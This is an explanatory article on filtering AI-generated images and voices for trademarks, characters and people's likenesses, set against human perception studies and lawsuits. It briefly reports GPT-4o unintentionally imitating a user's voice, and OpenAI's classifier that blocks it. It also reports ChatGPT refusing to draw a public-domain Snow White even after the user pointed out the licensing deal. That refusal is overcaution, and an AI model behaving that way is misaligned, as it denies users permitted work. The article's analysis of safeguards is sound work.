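Values are more abstract than brands, and the human reviewers also had trouble agreeing about them, so the exact figures are weak evidence about logos or characters. The method still applies to them, though. Agreement among models needs a separate check against human judgments, and that check should include a "no difference" option. If an operator asks a VLM which of two generated bottles looks more like Coca-Cola's, it may confidently choose one when most people would see no difference.

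VLMs can err in different directions on different tasks, so an operator can't assume that a VLM is generally strict or lenient. In the same study, VLMs also judged whether each value was present in a picture, and they were too cautious. People confirmed 187 of the 202 judgments in which the better method found a value, but the method missed 99 others that people had found. In the brand and character tests, VLMs reported too much.

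### What the human labels record

A high kappa means that a VLM reproduces the labels, so its usefulness depends on what people were asked when they made them.

| Source | How the labels arose | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Malarz and colleagues | Annotators looked for logos, brand names and trade dress | Recognition by people who are looking for a brand |
| *CopyJudge*, D-Rep pairs | People scored two images from 0 to 5 | Similarity |
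| *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* | For 50 unclear pictures, ten people who knew the characters judged resemblance | Similarity to a remembered character |
| Scharrenberg and Sun | The researchers wrote texts to fit each level | Similarity that the researchers intended |

These labels don't record whether consumers were confused about who made or approved something. Neither do the labels for the GPT-4V character detector, which came from researchers who knew the characters well. A VLM could match every label and still flag the Bad Spaniels dog toy, which people recognise as a joke about Jack Daniel's.

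Even the same reviewers can label the same images differently when they are given different lists of possible evidence. Lyu and colleagues had people review two lists for each image, one written from the prompt alone and one written after looking at the image. For attitudes to uncertainty, the majority found support in 16 of 120 judgments with the first list and 33 with the second. The better automatic method, which also used the second list, had a kappa of 0.65 with the reviewers' labels from that list and 0.45 with their labels from the first.

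Majority votes also set too high a threshold for trademark filters. Courts often look for confusion among 15 to 25 percent of consumers, but under a majority vote a picture is labelled harmless unless more than half of the labellers are confused. If a picture confuses 20 percent of people, the chance that at least six of ten random labellers are confused is below 1 percent. A VLM trained to match such labels would learn to pass pictures that a court might find infringing. The remedy is to record the share of people who gave each answer, for both the picture and a control picture, and to test whether the VLM can predict the difference between the two.

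## Generated voices and faces taken for real people

Recognition, similarity and confusion apply to people as well as to brands and characters. A *likeness* is a picture, recording or other representation from which others can identify a particular person. It doesn't have to be made from a photograph or recording of that person, so an impressionist's voice or a model-generated voice can be a likeness.

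A voice can sound like a person without anyone believing that the person is speaking, as when a comedian imitates a president. Listeners can also be convinced by a voice that bears little resemblance, as when a parent on a bad phone line accepts that a stranger is their son. "Sounds like this person" covers both recognition, where listeners name the speaker from memory, and similarity, where they compare two clips. Believing that the person spoke, or agreed to the use of their voice, corresponds to confusion.

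### GPT-4o and the user's own voice

OpenAI's GPT-4o could listen and reply in speech. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. The Decoder describes an example in which the model shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice like the user's, although nobody had asked for an imitation.

OpenAI trained the model to use preset voices it had created with voice actors, and added an output classifier. The classifier checks the audio while the model is speaking and blocks it if the voice doesn't match the chosen preset. This is much easier than detecting protected characters in pictures, because the classifier only has to recognize the allowed voices. It can block an imitation of a user without any earlier recording of that user.

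| Conversations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The recall figure means that the classifier caught every "meaningful deviation" in OpenAI's tests. These included samples of other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and recordings of people. OpenAI doesn't say how many clips it used or how far a voice had to drift to count as a meaningful deviation. A different preset voice is an obvious mismatch, so perfect recall on this set is weaker evidence that the classifier would catch a voice that moves only partway towards the user's.

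If half of the test conversations contained deviations, a precision of 0.96 would imply that the classifier wrongly blocked about 4 percent of the normal ones. If only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a deviation, the same classifier would block about 416 normal conversations in every 10,000 to catch 10 with deviations. OpenAI acknowledges that it disconnected more non-English conversations than necessary, although the precision figures for English and non-English conversations are almost equal.

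### Later voice models

*GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the voice models that OpenAI introduced in July 2026. The system checks speech during the conversation and can steer the reply, interrupt it or end the call. Testers also tried the models without these outer safeguards and found their handling of voice cloning and impersonation "policy-compliant by default". That suggests the models themselves have improved, but the card gives no precision or recall for matching voices, so a direct comparison with the 2024 result isn't possible.

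Google's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* lists related faults in the company's live translation model. The translated voice may shift after long pauses, change gender, or stay the same when several people talk in quick succession. A listener might then hear one participant's words in a voice that suggests another. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* page says all the company's generated audio carries a watermark. A detector can use the watermark to show that Google's AI made or edited the speech, but not whose voice people will hear in it.

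Developers can also create new voices with GPT-Live. To copy a voice from a recording, they must supply a second recording in which the speaker consents, and OpenAI rejects the request if the two speakers don't match. They don't need a consent recording to create a voice from a text description. OpenAI forbids descriptions that ask for a named person, but someone could innocently request a smooth, slightly raspy voice with a Southern accent and get one that resembles a well-known singer's. This is similar to "videogame, plumber" producing Mario, though how often it happens with voices is an open question.

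### How a program verifies a speaker or a face

An operator could try asking a general model whose voice is in a recording, much as the character tests asked vision-language models to name Batman. But companies may deliberately prevent their models from identifying real people. To protect privacy, OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify speakers from their voices, and raised its rate of correct refusals from 83 to 98 percent. A *speaker verification* system only decides whether two recordings come from the same person.

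The system computes an embedding of each recording and takes their cosine similarity, then answers "same" if the result is above a threshold. The developers choose the threshold by testing pairs whose speakers they know. These made-up results show the trade-off:

| Threshold | Same-person pairs rejected | Different-person pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.60 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.70 | 12% | 1% |

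The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common, here 4 percent. A bank would probably prefer a threshold of 0.70, because letting a thief into an account is worse than asking a customer to try again. A filter that must not miss a celebrity's voice might use 0.50 and accept more false alarms.

Face verification works in the same way. A program finds the face, crops and aligns it, and computes an embedding with a network trained to produce similar embeddings for photographs of the same person. Developers train such networks to ignore changes in pose, clothing and lighting, the kind of changes that caused errors in *CopyJudge*.

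Verification compares an output with one named person, but a filter for unrequested likenesses would have to compare it with everyone on a list. The chance of a false match would therefore grow with the length of the list, as it does with brands. If each comparison had a 0.1 percent chance of a false match, independently of the others, comparing an output with 600 people would produce at least one false match about 45 percent of the time (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰).

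### Can listeners tell a clone from the person?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested separately whether people think a voice sounds like a particular person and whether they think it is a real recording. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs, using only two short recordings of each speaker. ElevenLabs was also the source of the fake President Biden voice used in January 2024 phone calls that told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary.

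In the first experiment, 304 people listened to pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. The researchers didn't tell them that some voices might be artificial. They calculated how often each listener answered "same" and took the median across listeners.

| Pair of clips | Median share of "same" answers |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
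| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83.3% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11.1% |

The clones were convincing, but less so than real recordings. About 59 percent of listeners answered "same" for every pair of real clips from one person, while 27 percent did so for every pair that included a clone.

In the second experiment, 300 other people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4 percent of the real voices and 60.8 percent of the clones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge.

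Listeners took roughly 39 percent of the clones for real recordings. If hearing a match and believing that a voice is real were independent, listeners would do both for about a third of the clones (0.833 × 0.392 ≈ 0.33). This estimate is rough because different people took part in the two experiments, and someone who hears a familiar voice may be less inclined to suspect a machine. The listeners also knew they had to judge the voices, whereas a voter answering the phone has no such warning.

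*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners were consistently biased towards calling voice clones human. Listeners in the Barrington study called most clones artificial, so the strength of this bias seems to vary with the clones and the test. For faces, Barrington and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people did no better than chance at telling real headshots from generated ones. Those studies did not test whether people recognised the faces. Recognition also varies between viewers, since people more easily recognise faces from their own racial group or the group they see most.

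### Where machines and listeners disagree

Barrington and colleagues used a speaker-verification model to match each speaker with the most similar voice among the others. Listeners seldom thought the two were the same person. This is only weak evidence that the model and the listeners disagree, because the closest of about 200 voices may still not be very close. The average cosine similarity was 0.6, and the model might also have judged many of the pairs to be different people.

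Tang and Groh (2026) made a much larger comparison in *VIPBench*, collecting 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 American public figures. Each pair of clips began with a real recording of one of these figures.

| Second recording | "Same person" answers |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| Another real recording of that person | 69% |
| A clone of that person | 59% |
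| A real recording of someone else | 26% |
| A clone of someone else | 27% |

The researchers emphasise that listeners judged a clone and its source to be different people in 41 percent of responses. However, listeners also gave that answer for 31 percent of control pairs, which contained two real recordings of the same person, because people sound different from one interview to the next. Cloning therefore accounts for only about 10 percentage points. The recordings in the Barrington study were probably more uniform because speakers made them with a single web application, which may be why its listeners matched real voices so much better.

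Tang and Groh then compared the listeners with 11 speech models. Because the listeners disagreed with one another, even a perfect model could have explained only 70.5 percent of the variation in how often they answered "same". The best model explained 43.0 percent, or 61 percent of what was possible. It had an equal error rate of 12 percent at identifying the true speaker, but its match to listeners was as close as that of models with error rates below 2 percent. A model that is better at verifying speakers therefore isn't necessarily better at predicting what people hear.

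For all 11 models, listeners answered "same" less often for generated voices with high similarity scores than the same scores on real recordings would predict. An operator who set an output filter's threshold using real recordings would therefore flag some outputs that most people wouldn't take for the person. The size of this gap may be specific to the one commercial system that made the voices.

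Models can also miss differences that people hear. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, cloned the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. The 67 listeners rated the accented clones as less like the original voices than the standard clones were overall, though the difference wasn't reliable for one of the three cloning tools. They also found the clones easier to understand than the originals, especially for accented speakers. The tools may have weakened the accents and so made the speakers less recognisable.

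Three of five verification models also placed the accented clones farther from their originals. But accented speakers varied more between their real recordings, and when the researchers subtracted this variation, the difference disappeared in all five models. The two groups of recordings came from different collections, so something other than accent may have affected the ratings. The researchers also excluded listeners from the accented speakers' dialect region. Those listeners might have been the best at noticing a missing accent, and they are more like the friends and neighbours whose recognition would matter to the speaker.

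### The dispute over Sky

OpenAI released Sky, one of ChatGPT's preset voices, in September 2023. In May 2024, after OpenAI demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT, many listeners thought Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. Johansson called the voice "eerily similar" to her own, and OpenAI paused it. The GPT-4o classifier could not have prevented this dispute, because it would have treated Sky as an approved voice.

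NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Arizona State University researchers used several AI models to compare ChatGPT's Sky voice with the voices of Johansson and about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98 percent of the actresses' voices, so about 12 were at least as close. The models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar to Sky than Johansson was. Sky was slightly higher in pitch and less breathy than Johansson, but their estimated vocal tract lengths were the same. The lead researcher concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* (2024) reports that a separate expert found no match.

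These scores are evidence about whether Sky was made from Johansson's voice. If Sky were a direct clone, Johansson should usually rank first, so the results fit OpenAI's account that it had hired another actress. The scores don't settle whether the public heard Sky as Johansson, because listeners can mistake two different people for the same person, as they did in about a quarter of responses in the Tang and Groh experiment.

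A survey could answer that question. One group would hear Sky and another would hear a control, such as a different actress reading the same words with similar energy. The interviewer would ask, "Whose voice is this, if you know?" and only later whether that person had recorded it or agreed to its use. Suppose 30 percent of the Sky group named Johansson and 8 percent thought she had taken part, compared with 4 percent and 2 percent of the control group. Subtracting the control figures would give net recognition of 26 percent and net confusion of 6 percent. The survey would have to exclude people who had read about the dispute, which would have been difficult by June 2024. The expert would also have to decide whether to show respondents the one-word post, "her", that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published on the day of the release, since many real users had seen it.

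The post is also evidence of intent, as are Altman's two requests to license Johansson's voice, the second made two days before the launch. But OpenAI says it hired Sky's actress months before Altman first contacted Johansson, and its technology chief, Mira Murati, said she hadn't known what Johansson sounded like. Fortune (2024) quotes OpenAI's statement that AI voices "should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice". It remained unknown whether Altman told the casting team to use Johansson as a model. If he did, that would prove that OpenAI wanted a resemblance, but not that Sky sounded like her. A resemblance that nobody intended could still make users think of Johansson.

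### Whose recognition the law requires

In the United States, rights in a person's likeness come mostly from state law. The best-known voice case, *Midler v. Ford* (1988), resembles the Sky dispute. Ford's advertising agency asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in a commercial, and when her agent refused, it hired one of her former backing singers and told her to imitate Midler. A federal appeals court held that California law forbids deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. Such a claim requires both a widely known voice and deliberate imitation, so it suits a hired sound-alike much better than a voice a model produces by accident.

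Other laws look for different reactions:

| Law | What it asks about the output | Whose perception |
|---|---|---|
| California's likeness statute, for photographs | Can a viewer reasonably tell that it shows the person complaining? | Someone looking with the naked eye |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024), for voices | Is the sound readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual? | Not specified |
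| Lanham Act, false endorsement | Are people likely to think the person sponsored or approved something? | Relevant consumers |
| EU AI Act, definition of a deepfake | Does it resemble an existing person and falsely appear authentic? | "A person" |

California's photograph test is close to a similarity test, because a viewer can compare the picture with the person complaining without having heard of them. The ELVIS Act covers simulated voices as well as real ones and doesn't require fame, but it leaves open whether recognition by a speaker's family and colleagues is enough. False endorsement requires confusion. The EU definition of deepfakes combines resemblance with a false belief, and the EU rule creates a duty to disclose them rather than a right to control one's likeness.

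McDermott (2026) reports in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* that the US Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the bill on 18 June 2026. If enacted, it would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness. The version introduced in 2025 covers highly realistic replicas that are "readily identifiable" as an individual, and it protects private people as well as celebrities. A filter can't hold reference recordings of everyone, so it couldn't recognise most of the people such a law would protect. For an assistant with a few preset voices, checking that the model uses only those voices avoids much of this problem, provided that someone has first asked listeners whom the voices remind them of.

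## False negatives and how to count them

False negatives are much harder to count than false alarms. A user may complain when a filter blocks a harmless picture, but a harmful picture that gets through looks to the operator like any other delivered picture. An operator can therefore run a filter for years without knowing how many harmful pictures it has passed.

### Four ways to miss a Gruffalo

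Heise online's *KI-Kopien des Grüffelo* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Axel Scheffler, the illustrator of the *Gruffalo* picture books, was considering legal action against AI companies. He had seen generated pictures showing the Gruffalo in Silicon Valley and at Oktoberfest, according to TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is 'seriously considering' suing AI companies*. TechRadar's reporter then tested whether ChatGPT and Gemini would recreate Scheffler's characters.

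Like Getty's searches for watermarks, this was an existence test, so it can't show how often the character gets past a company's safeguards. A Gruffalo that a tester asks for is also a requested one. The character is still useful for explaining why filters miss things, because very different faults can have the same result. Here are four imaginary pictures that a filter might pass:

| Picture | Why the filter passes it | Likely remedy |
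|---|---|---|
| The Gruffalo, drawn much as in the books | The reference collection has no picture of him | Add some |
| The Gruffalo drinking in a crowded beer tent | His similarity score is 0.68 and the threshold is 0.70 | Lower the threshold, or crop the picture to the character |
| A book cover with the series' lettering and layout but a new monster | The filter looks for characters and logos, but the cue is trade dress | Train a detector on the covers' overall look |
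| An original monster beside the words "the next official Gruffalo story" | The confusion comes from the context | Check pictures and text together |

Operators often respond to a miss by lowering the threshold, but this reliably helps only with the beer tent. If the collection doesn't include the Gruffalo, his score depends on how closely he resembles the other monsters in it. A threshold low enough to catch him would also flag many harmless monsters.

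To find the cause of a miss, the operator can first check whether the original was in the collection. If it was, the score shows how far the threshold would have to move. If the score is very low even though people recognise the source, the filter is probably measuring the wrong feature. If people who see the whole page are confused but people who see only the picture are not, context is probably the cause.

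### Less famous works

The latest Gruffalo book is the UK's bestselling book of the year, according to CBS News' *The return of the Gruffalo*, but a filter's designer in California might think of Mickey Mouse long before the Gruffalo. Many characters are famous in only one country or language.

Diemer's *«Globi und die dreisten Diebe»* (2026) reports that ChatGPT copies Globi, a Swiss children's character. It says that AI companies don't dare to touch Mickey Mouse, while the heroes of German-language children's books have no such protection. The claim about Mickey Mouse is too strong, since VN.ai got protected characters from all 15 models it tested. The difference in treatment is still plausible, and German publishers have gone to court over it. Penguin Random House sued OpenAI in Munich in March 2026 over *Der kleine Drache Kokosnuss*, a series about a little dragon (Deutschlandfunk, *"Der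 kleine Drache Kokosnuss" in den Fängen der KI*, 2026).

In August the publisher Carlsen filed another suit, together with the author and illustrator of *Das NEINhorn*, a 2019 picture book about a unicorn that says no. ZDFheute's *Rechte verletzt?* reports Carlsen's allegation that even the simplest prompts produce NEINhorn stories with illustrations that are hard to tell from the originals. Carlsen also alleges that ChatGPT then offers further stories without being asked, includes other characters and places from the books that the user never mentioned, and offers complete print templates with a cover, an imprint page, a false order number and the publisher's logo.

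If Carlsen is right, the extra characters and the logo are unrequested content, even though the user asked for the NEINhorn. The templates also show how context can cause confusion. An order number means nothing by itself, and a filter that checks one picture at a time might pass every page, but a parent who finds the printed book could easily mistake it for a genuine one.

These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and they don't show which safeguard failed. OpenAI's filter may have no reference pictures of the NEINhorn, or OpenAI may not check for book characters at all. Less famous characters probably appear by accident less often than Mario, because fewer training pictures link them to ordinary words. A filter with a short reference list would miss a larger share of these characters' accidental appearances, though there may be fewer such appearances overall.

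Some marks are too small or too personal for anyone to have listed. In *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well*, May (2026) reports that ChatGPT put real cartoonists' names on fake *New Yorker* cartoons. One had Brendan Loper's "BLOPER" signature in the corner. Most people wouldn't recognise it, but a reader who did might well believe Loper drew the cartoon.

### Rare harms and low precision

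Suppose a generator makes a million pictures, of which 1,000 (0.1 percent) are harmful. Suppose also that a filter checks them with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent.

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,880 | 979,120 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 20,880 flags are correct, so precision is about 4 percent. Precision is low because the *base rate*, the share of all pictures that are harmful, is low. Two percent of the 999,000 harmless pictures is far more than 90 percent of the 1,000 harmful ones. If 1 percent of the pictures were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of about 31 percent. To reach 50 percent at the original base rate, the designer would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.09 percent. A false-positive rate of 18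 percent, which is consistent with the UNBRANDING accuracy figures for one leading vision-language model, would mean about 180,000 false alarms.

Many operators have people review the flagged pictures. In this example the reviewers would confirm 900 and clear the rest, which gives the operator the filter's precision but not its sensitivity. They would get the same result whether the filter had missed 10 harmful pictures, for a sensitivity of 99 percent, or 10,000, for a sensitivity of 8 percent.

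### Auditing the pictures that passed

The direct solution is to review a random sample of the pictures that passed. In the example, 100 of 979,120 are harmful, or about one in 9,800. The same formula that gives the rule of three also gives the sample needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 100/979,120) ≈ 29,300.

Reviewing the sample at ten seconds per picture would take one person about 81 hours. The sample would contain three misses on average. If the reviewer found three, the best estimate would be 100 misses in total, with a 95 percent interval from about 21 to 293. Sensitivity could then be from 75 to 98 percent.

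That calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful picture. A reviewer who has never read a German picture book will pass the NEINhorn just as the filter did. If reviewers recognise only half of the misses, they need to check about 58,700 pictures for the same chance of finding one. The operator can reduce this problem by recruiting reviewers from different countries and age groups and asking them to mark anything that reminds them of an existing character, brand or person. The operator can then survey a larger group about only the marked pictures, since one person's reaction cannot show whether a picture confuses 5 percent of viewers or 25 percent.

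A second program can reduce the reviewing needed to find misses, particularly if it works differently from the filter. Suppose the filter compares pictures with a reference collection, and the operator runs a vision-language model on everything that passed. The model marks 1 percent of the harmless pictures and 70 of the 100 misses, about 9,860 pictures altogether. People reviewing all of these would find 70 misses with a third of the work the random sample needs to find about three.

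The remaining 30 are still hidden, but the operator can estimate their number by running the model on the 900 harmful pictures that the filter caught. If the model marks 630 of them (70 percent) and is equally good at finding the filter's misses, then the 70 misses it found imply 70 / 0.7 = 100 in total. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many fish are in a lake from the share of tagged fish in a second catch.

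This estimate is weak because it assumes that the two programs fail independently. A blurred, half-hidden logo is hard for both to detect, and both may fail to recognize an obscure character. If the model therefore found only 20 of the 100 misses, the operator would estimate 20 / 0.7, or about 29. A modest random sample is still worthwhile as a check, because it doesn't depend on what any program can detect.

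Complaints take even less work to collect, but, as in the Getty case, nobody knows what share of users report what they see. The owner of an obscure character may never see the picture.

### Setting a threshold from 99 examples

An operator who has collected some confirmed harmful pictures can use them to choose the threshold. *Conformal risk control*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2022, does this with a guarantee about future misses. In the simplest case, the operator picks the highest threshold for which

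(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

- n is the number of confirmed harmful examples.
- m is the number of them that the filter would miss at that threshold.
- α is the highest acceptable miss rate.

With 99 examples and a target of 5 percent, (m + 1) / 100 can be at most 0.05, so the filter may miss at most four examples. The operator sorts the examples by score and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. If the five lowest scores are 0.12, 0.19, 0.27, 0.33 and 0.41, the filter should flag everything that scores 0.41 or more.

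This works because the next harmful picture, if it comes from the same source as the 99 examples and no scores are tied, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses it only if its score is below 0.41, which puts it in one of the five lowest places. The chance of that is 5 in 100. This holds even if the scores aren't real probabilities or the filter is bad. A bad filter will need a very low threshold and so raise more false alarms, which the method doesn't limit.

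The 5 percent is an average over all the samples of 99 that the operator might have drawn. For any one sample, the true miss rate has about a 45 percent chance of being above 5 percent and about a 2.5 percent chance of being above 10 percent. An operator who wants to be at least 95 percent sure that the rate is at most 5 percent should allow only one miss among the 99, not four. With fewer than 19 examples, even a filter that misses none of them cannot be shown to meet the 5 percent average.

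The method can fail completely when originals are missing from the reference collection. Suppose seven of the 99 examples show characters that aren't in the collection, and the filter gives each of them a score of 0. Any threshold above 0 would miss all seven, which is more than the four allowed, so the threshold would have to be 0 and the filter would flag every picture. This would be a sign that the collection needs more characters.

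The method can also use graded harms, which suits harms that depend on perception. The operator can count the share of viewers whom each passed picture confuses, rather than counting each miss as 1, and replace m with the sum of these shares. With 99 examples and a 5 percent target, the sum can again be at most 4. Twenty passed pictures that each confuse 20 percent of people would reach this limit, and so would four that confuse everybody. A court that looks for confusion among 15 percent of consumers might not treat those two cases alike, so an operator worried about lawsuits may prefer to count only pictures above such a level.

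### When the sample no longer fits

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the sample and the future harmful pictures are alike enough that their order carries no information. An operator can easily violate this by taking the 99 examples from pictures the filter has already flagged. Those all score above the old threshold, so the filter appears to miss nothing. An unbiased sample has to include pictures the filter passed. If 0.1 percent of pictures are harmful, the operator would have to review about 99,000 random pictures to find 99 harmful ones.

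Prompts written to provoke characters yield examples far more quickly, but a threshold set using those examples would be right for pictures from those prompts and may not be right for others. If the provoked pictures show a character large and facing the viewer, while accidental characters are usually small and in the background, the filter will miss more of the accidental ones than the target allows.

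A miss rate measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for a new one, even if the sample was perfect. The new model may draw the same characters from new angles or in a different style, which changes their scores while the threshold stays the same. The miss rate could rise from 5 percent to 15 percent without any change in the number of flags. Improving the model can also raise the miss rate. If a developer stops it from drawing obvious copies, fewer harmful pictures will appear, but the remaining ones will be subtler and the filter may miss a larger share of them. The operator needs a fresh sample for each new model, and probably after each major film release, because users will start writing prompts about the film.

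Labelling errors can push the threshold either way. If labellers wrongly include some harmless pictures, these will tend to score low and use up the four permitted misses. The threshold then has to drop, which causes unnecessary false alarms. Leaving out subtle harmful pictures is worse. Suppose labellers recognise 80 percent of the harmful pictures, and the filter misses all the others. The filter meets its 5 percent target on the recognised pictures, but its true miss rate is 0.8 × 5 + 20 = 24 percent. This example may be plausible, because people and programs tend to find the same pictures difficult.

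### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

An operator may also want to know how common something is, such as what share of pictures of cola contain a recognisable brand. People's labels are reliable but expensive, and a vision-language model's labels are cheap but biased. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and other colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels to correct the average of the machine labels:

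estimate = average machine label on the large set + average of (human label − machine label) on the small set.

Suppose the model labels 100,000 pictures and finds a brand in 30 percent. People and the model then both label a random sample of 1,000 other pictures from the same source. People find a brand in 250, the model finds one in 290, and both find one in 240. The model therefore found a brand in 50 pictures where people did not, and missed 10 that people found. The average correction is (10 − 50) / 1,000, or −4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 26 percent.

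The 95 percent interval is plus or minus 1.5 points. With the 1,000 human labels alone, the estimate would be 25 percent plus or minus 2.7 points, and people would have to label about 3,100 pictures to match the narrower interval. Using the model reduces the labeling needed because its errors vary less from picture to picture than the presence of brands does. If the model were wrong half the time, the correction would be as uncertain as the estimate from human labels alone.

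The basic formula for combining human and machine labels is a poor choice for counting rare misses. Suppose one in 10,000 passed pictures is harmful, and the model wrongly marks 1 percent of the harmless ones. The correction consists almost entirely of the model's false alarms, and the interval would be about ten times as wide as with the human labels alone. Later versions of the method reduce the weight on the machine labels when they don't help, which avoids widening the interval but also gives up most of the benefit. For rare misses, the model is more useful for choosing which pictures people review.

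The method could, however, help estimate confusion. Instead of surveying 400 people about each of 500 pictures, an operator could do this for only 50, chosen at random, have a model predict the net confusion for all 500, and correct the average prediction with the 50 survey results. That takes 20,000 interviews instead of 200,000. The operator would get an estimate of the average confusion across the 500 pictures, but couldn't use it to decide which ones to block.

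### The costs of misses and false alarms

No statistical method can choose the target miss rate, because this depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a picture is harmful, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Passing the picture has an expected cost of p × M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

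If a false alarm costs 5 cents because the user has to generate another picture, and a miss costs $50, the operator should block anything with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful. A filter with 4 percent precision can then be worth running. In the million-picture example, the 19,980 false alarms would cost about $1,000 and the 900 catches would save $45,000. If a miss cost only $1, the catches would save $900 and the filter would not be worth running. Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost of a miss. Most misses probably cost nothing because the user deletes the picture, while a few could lead to a lawsuit. In the Getty case, one probable UK recipient of a watermark was enough for each version of the model.

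Misses mostly hurt rights holders, who have no say in the threshold, while false alarms hurt users. With an average false-positive rate of 2 percent, most users might never notice the filter, while someone designing wine labels finds nearly every picture blocked. Parodies like the Bad Spaniels dog toy would also tend to be blocked, because the more closely a parody imitates its target, the higher its similarity score.

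Companies sometimes refuse more than they need to. In MediaPost's *snow white and the seven prompts*, ChatGPT declined to draw Snow White even after the user pointed out that Disney had just agreed to license characters to OpenAI. The Brothers Grimm published the fairy tale more than a century before Disney's film, so anyone may draw a Snow White who doesn't copy Disney's version. ChatGPT refused the request itself, whereas an output filter might have done better because it could have checked whether the finished picture showed Disney's heroine.

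An operator can also make false alarms less harmful without making them rarer. Replacing a doubtful bottle with another bottle barely affects most users, so the threshold for doing it can be low. Refusing the request or suspending an account should require much stronger evidence. Replacement would still fail parodists because it removes the resemblance they wanted, and a chance to explain the picture to a human reviewer would help them more.

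### The studios' case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. and others filed a similar suit that September. These suits focus on the pictures users receive, whereas most earlier suits against AI developers focused on training, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025). The studios argue that Midjourney already filters "adult content" and gore and could use such technology to enforce copyright. Midjourney replied that it cannot actively police tens of millions of users and relies on copyright owners to notify it.

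The studios' argument shows that Midjourney can check pictures on a large scale, but not that infringement is as easy to detect as gore. The lawyer Yelena Ambartsumian told Bloomberg that deciding whether an output infringes "is not so simple". Another lawyer, Randall McCarthy, pointed out that users may change a picture before they do anything with it, so the output may not be the finished work. Both points are stronger for borderline pictures than for a clear picture of Darth Vader, and the studios could supply reference images of their own characters. Midjourney relies on notices from owners, who, as in any system based on complaints, can report only the pictures that somebody has spotted.

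Filters may also affect a company's liability for *contributory infringement*, which means helping others to infringe. In 1984 the US Supreme Court cleared Sony over its video recorder because the device had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it found the file-sharing company Grokster liable because it had promoted its service for copying films. Ambartsumian thinks copyright controls would make Midjourney look more like Sony, which would give it a legal reason to filter. But she also says users like to generate recognisable characters, so Midjourney has a commercial reason not to filter them.

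In July 2026 Midjourney asked the court to rule in its favour on the contributory claim, citing a March Supreme Court decision that limited the liability of internet service providers. The studios responded that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the motion was still pending in mid-October.

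Under an agreement the court approved on 29 September, Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The copy includes captions and any embeddings that Midjourney kept. The experts could use the captions to investigate which ordinary words the models learned to associate with a character. But to find out how often users receive such characters without asking for them, they would need a random sample of prompts and outputs, which Getty never obtained from Stability.

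### ByteDance's agreement with Hollywood

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has negotiated with the studios instead. In February 2026, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), Hollywood's trade group, sent it a cease-and-desist letter about its video model Seedance and its image model Seedream, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* (Chen, 2026) reports that the two sides signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 August.

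The agreement covers both models, which people use through TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina. ETtoday's *生成電影角色引發版權疑慮 字節跳動與好萊塢現達成AI著作權協議* (2026) reports that the parties will strengthen copyright safeguards and keep working on them together, and that ByteDance says its newer versions already have stronger protections. VN.ai's tests partly support that claim, since they found better results for Seedance after the studios' demands.

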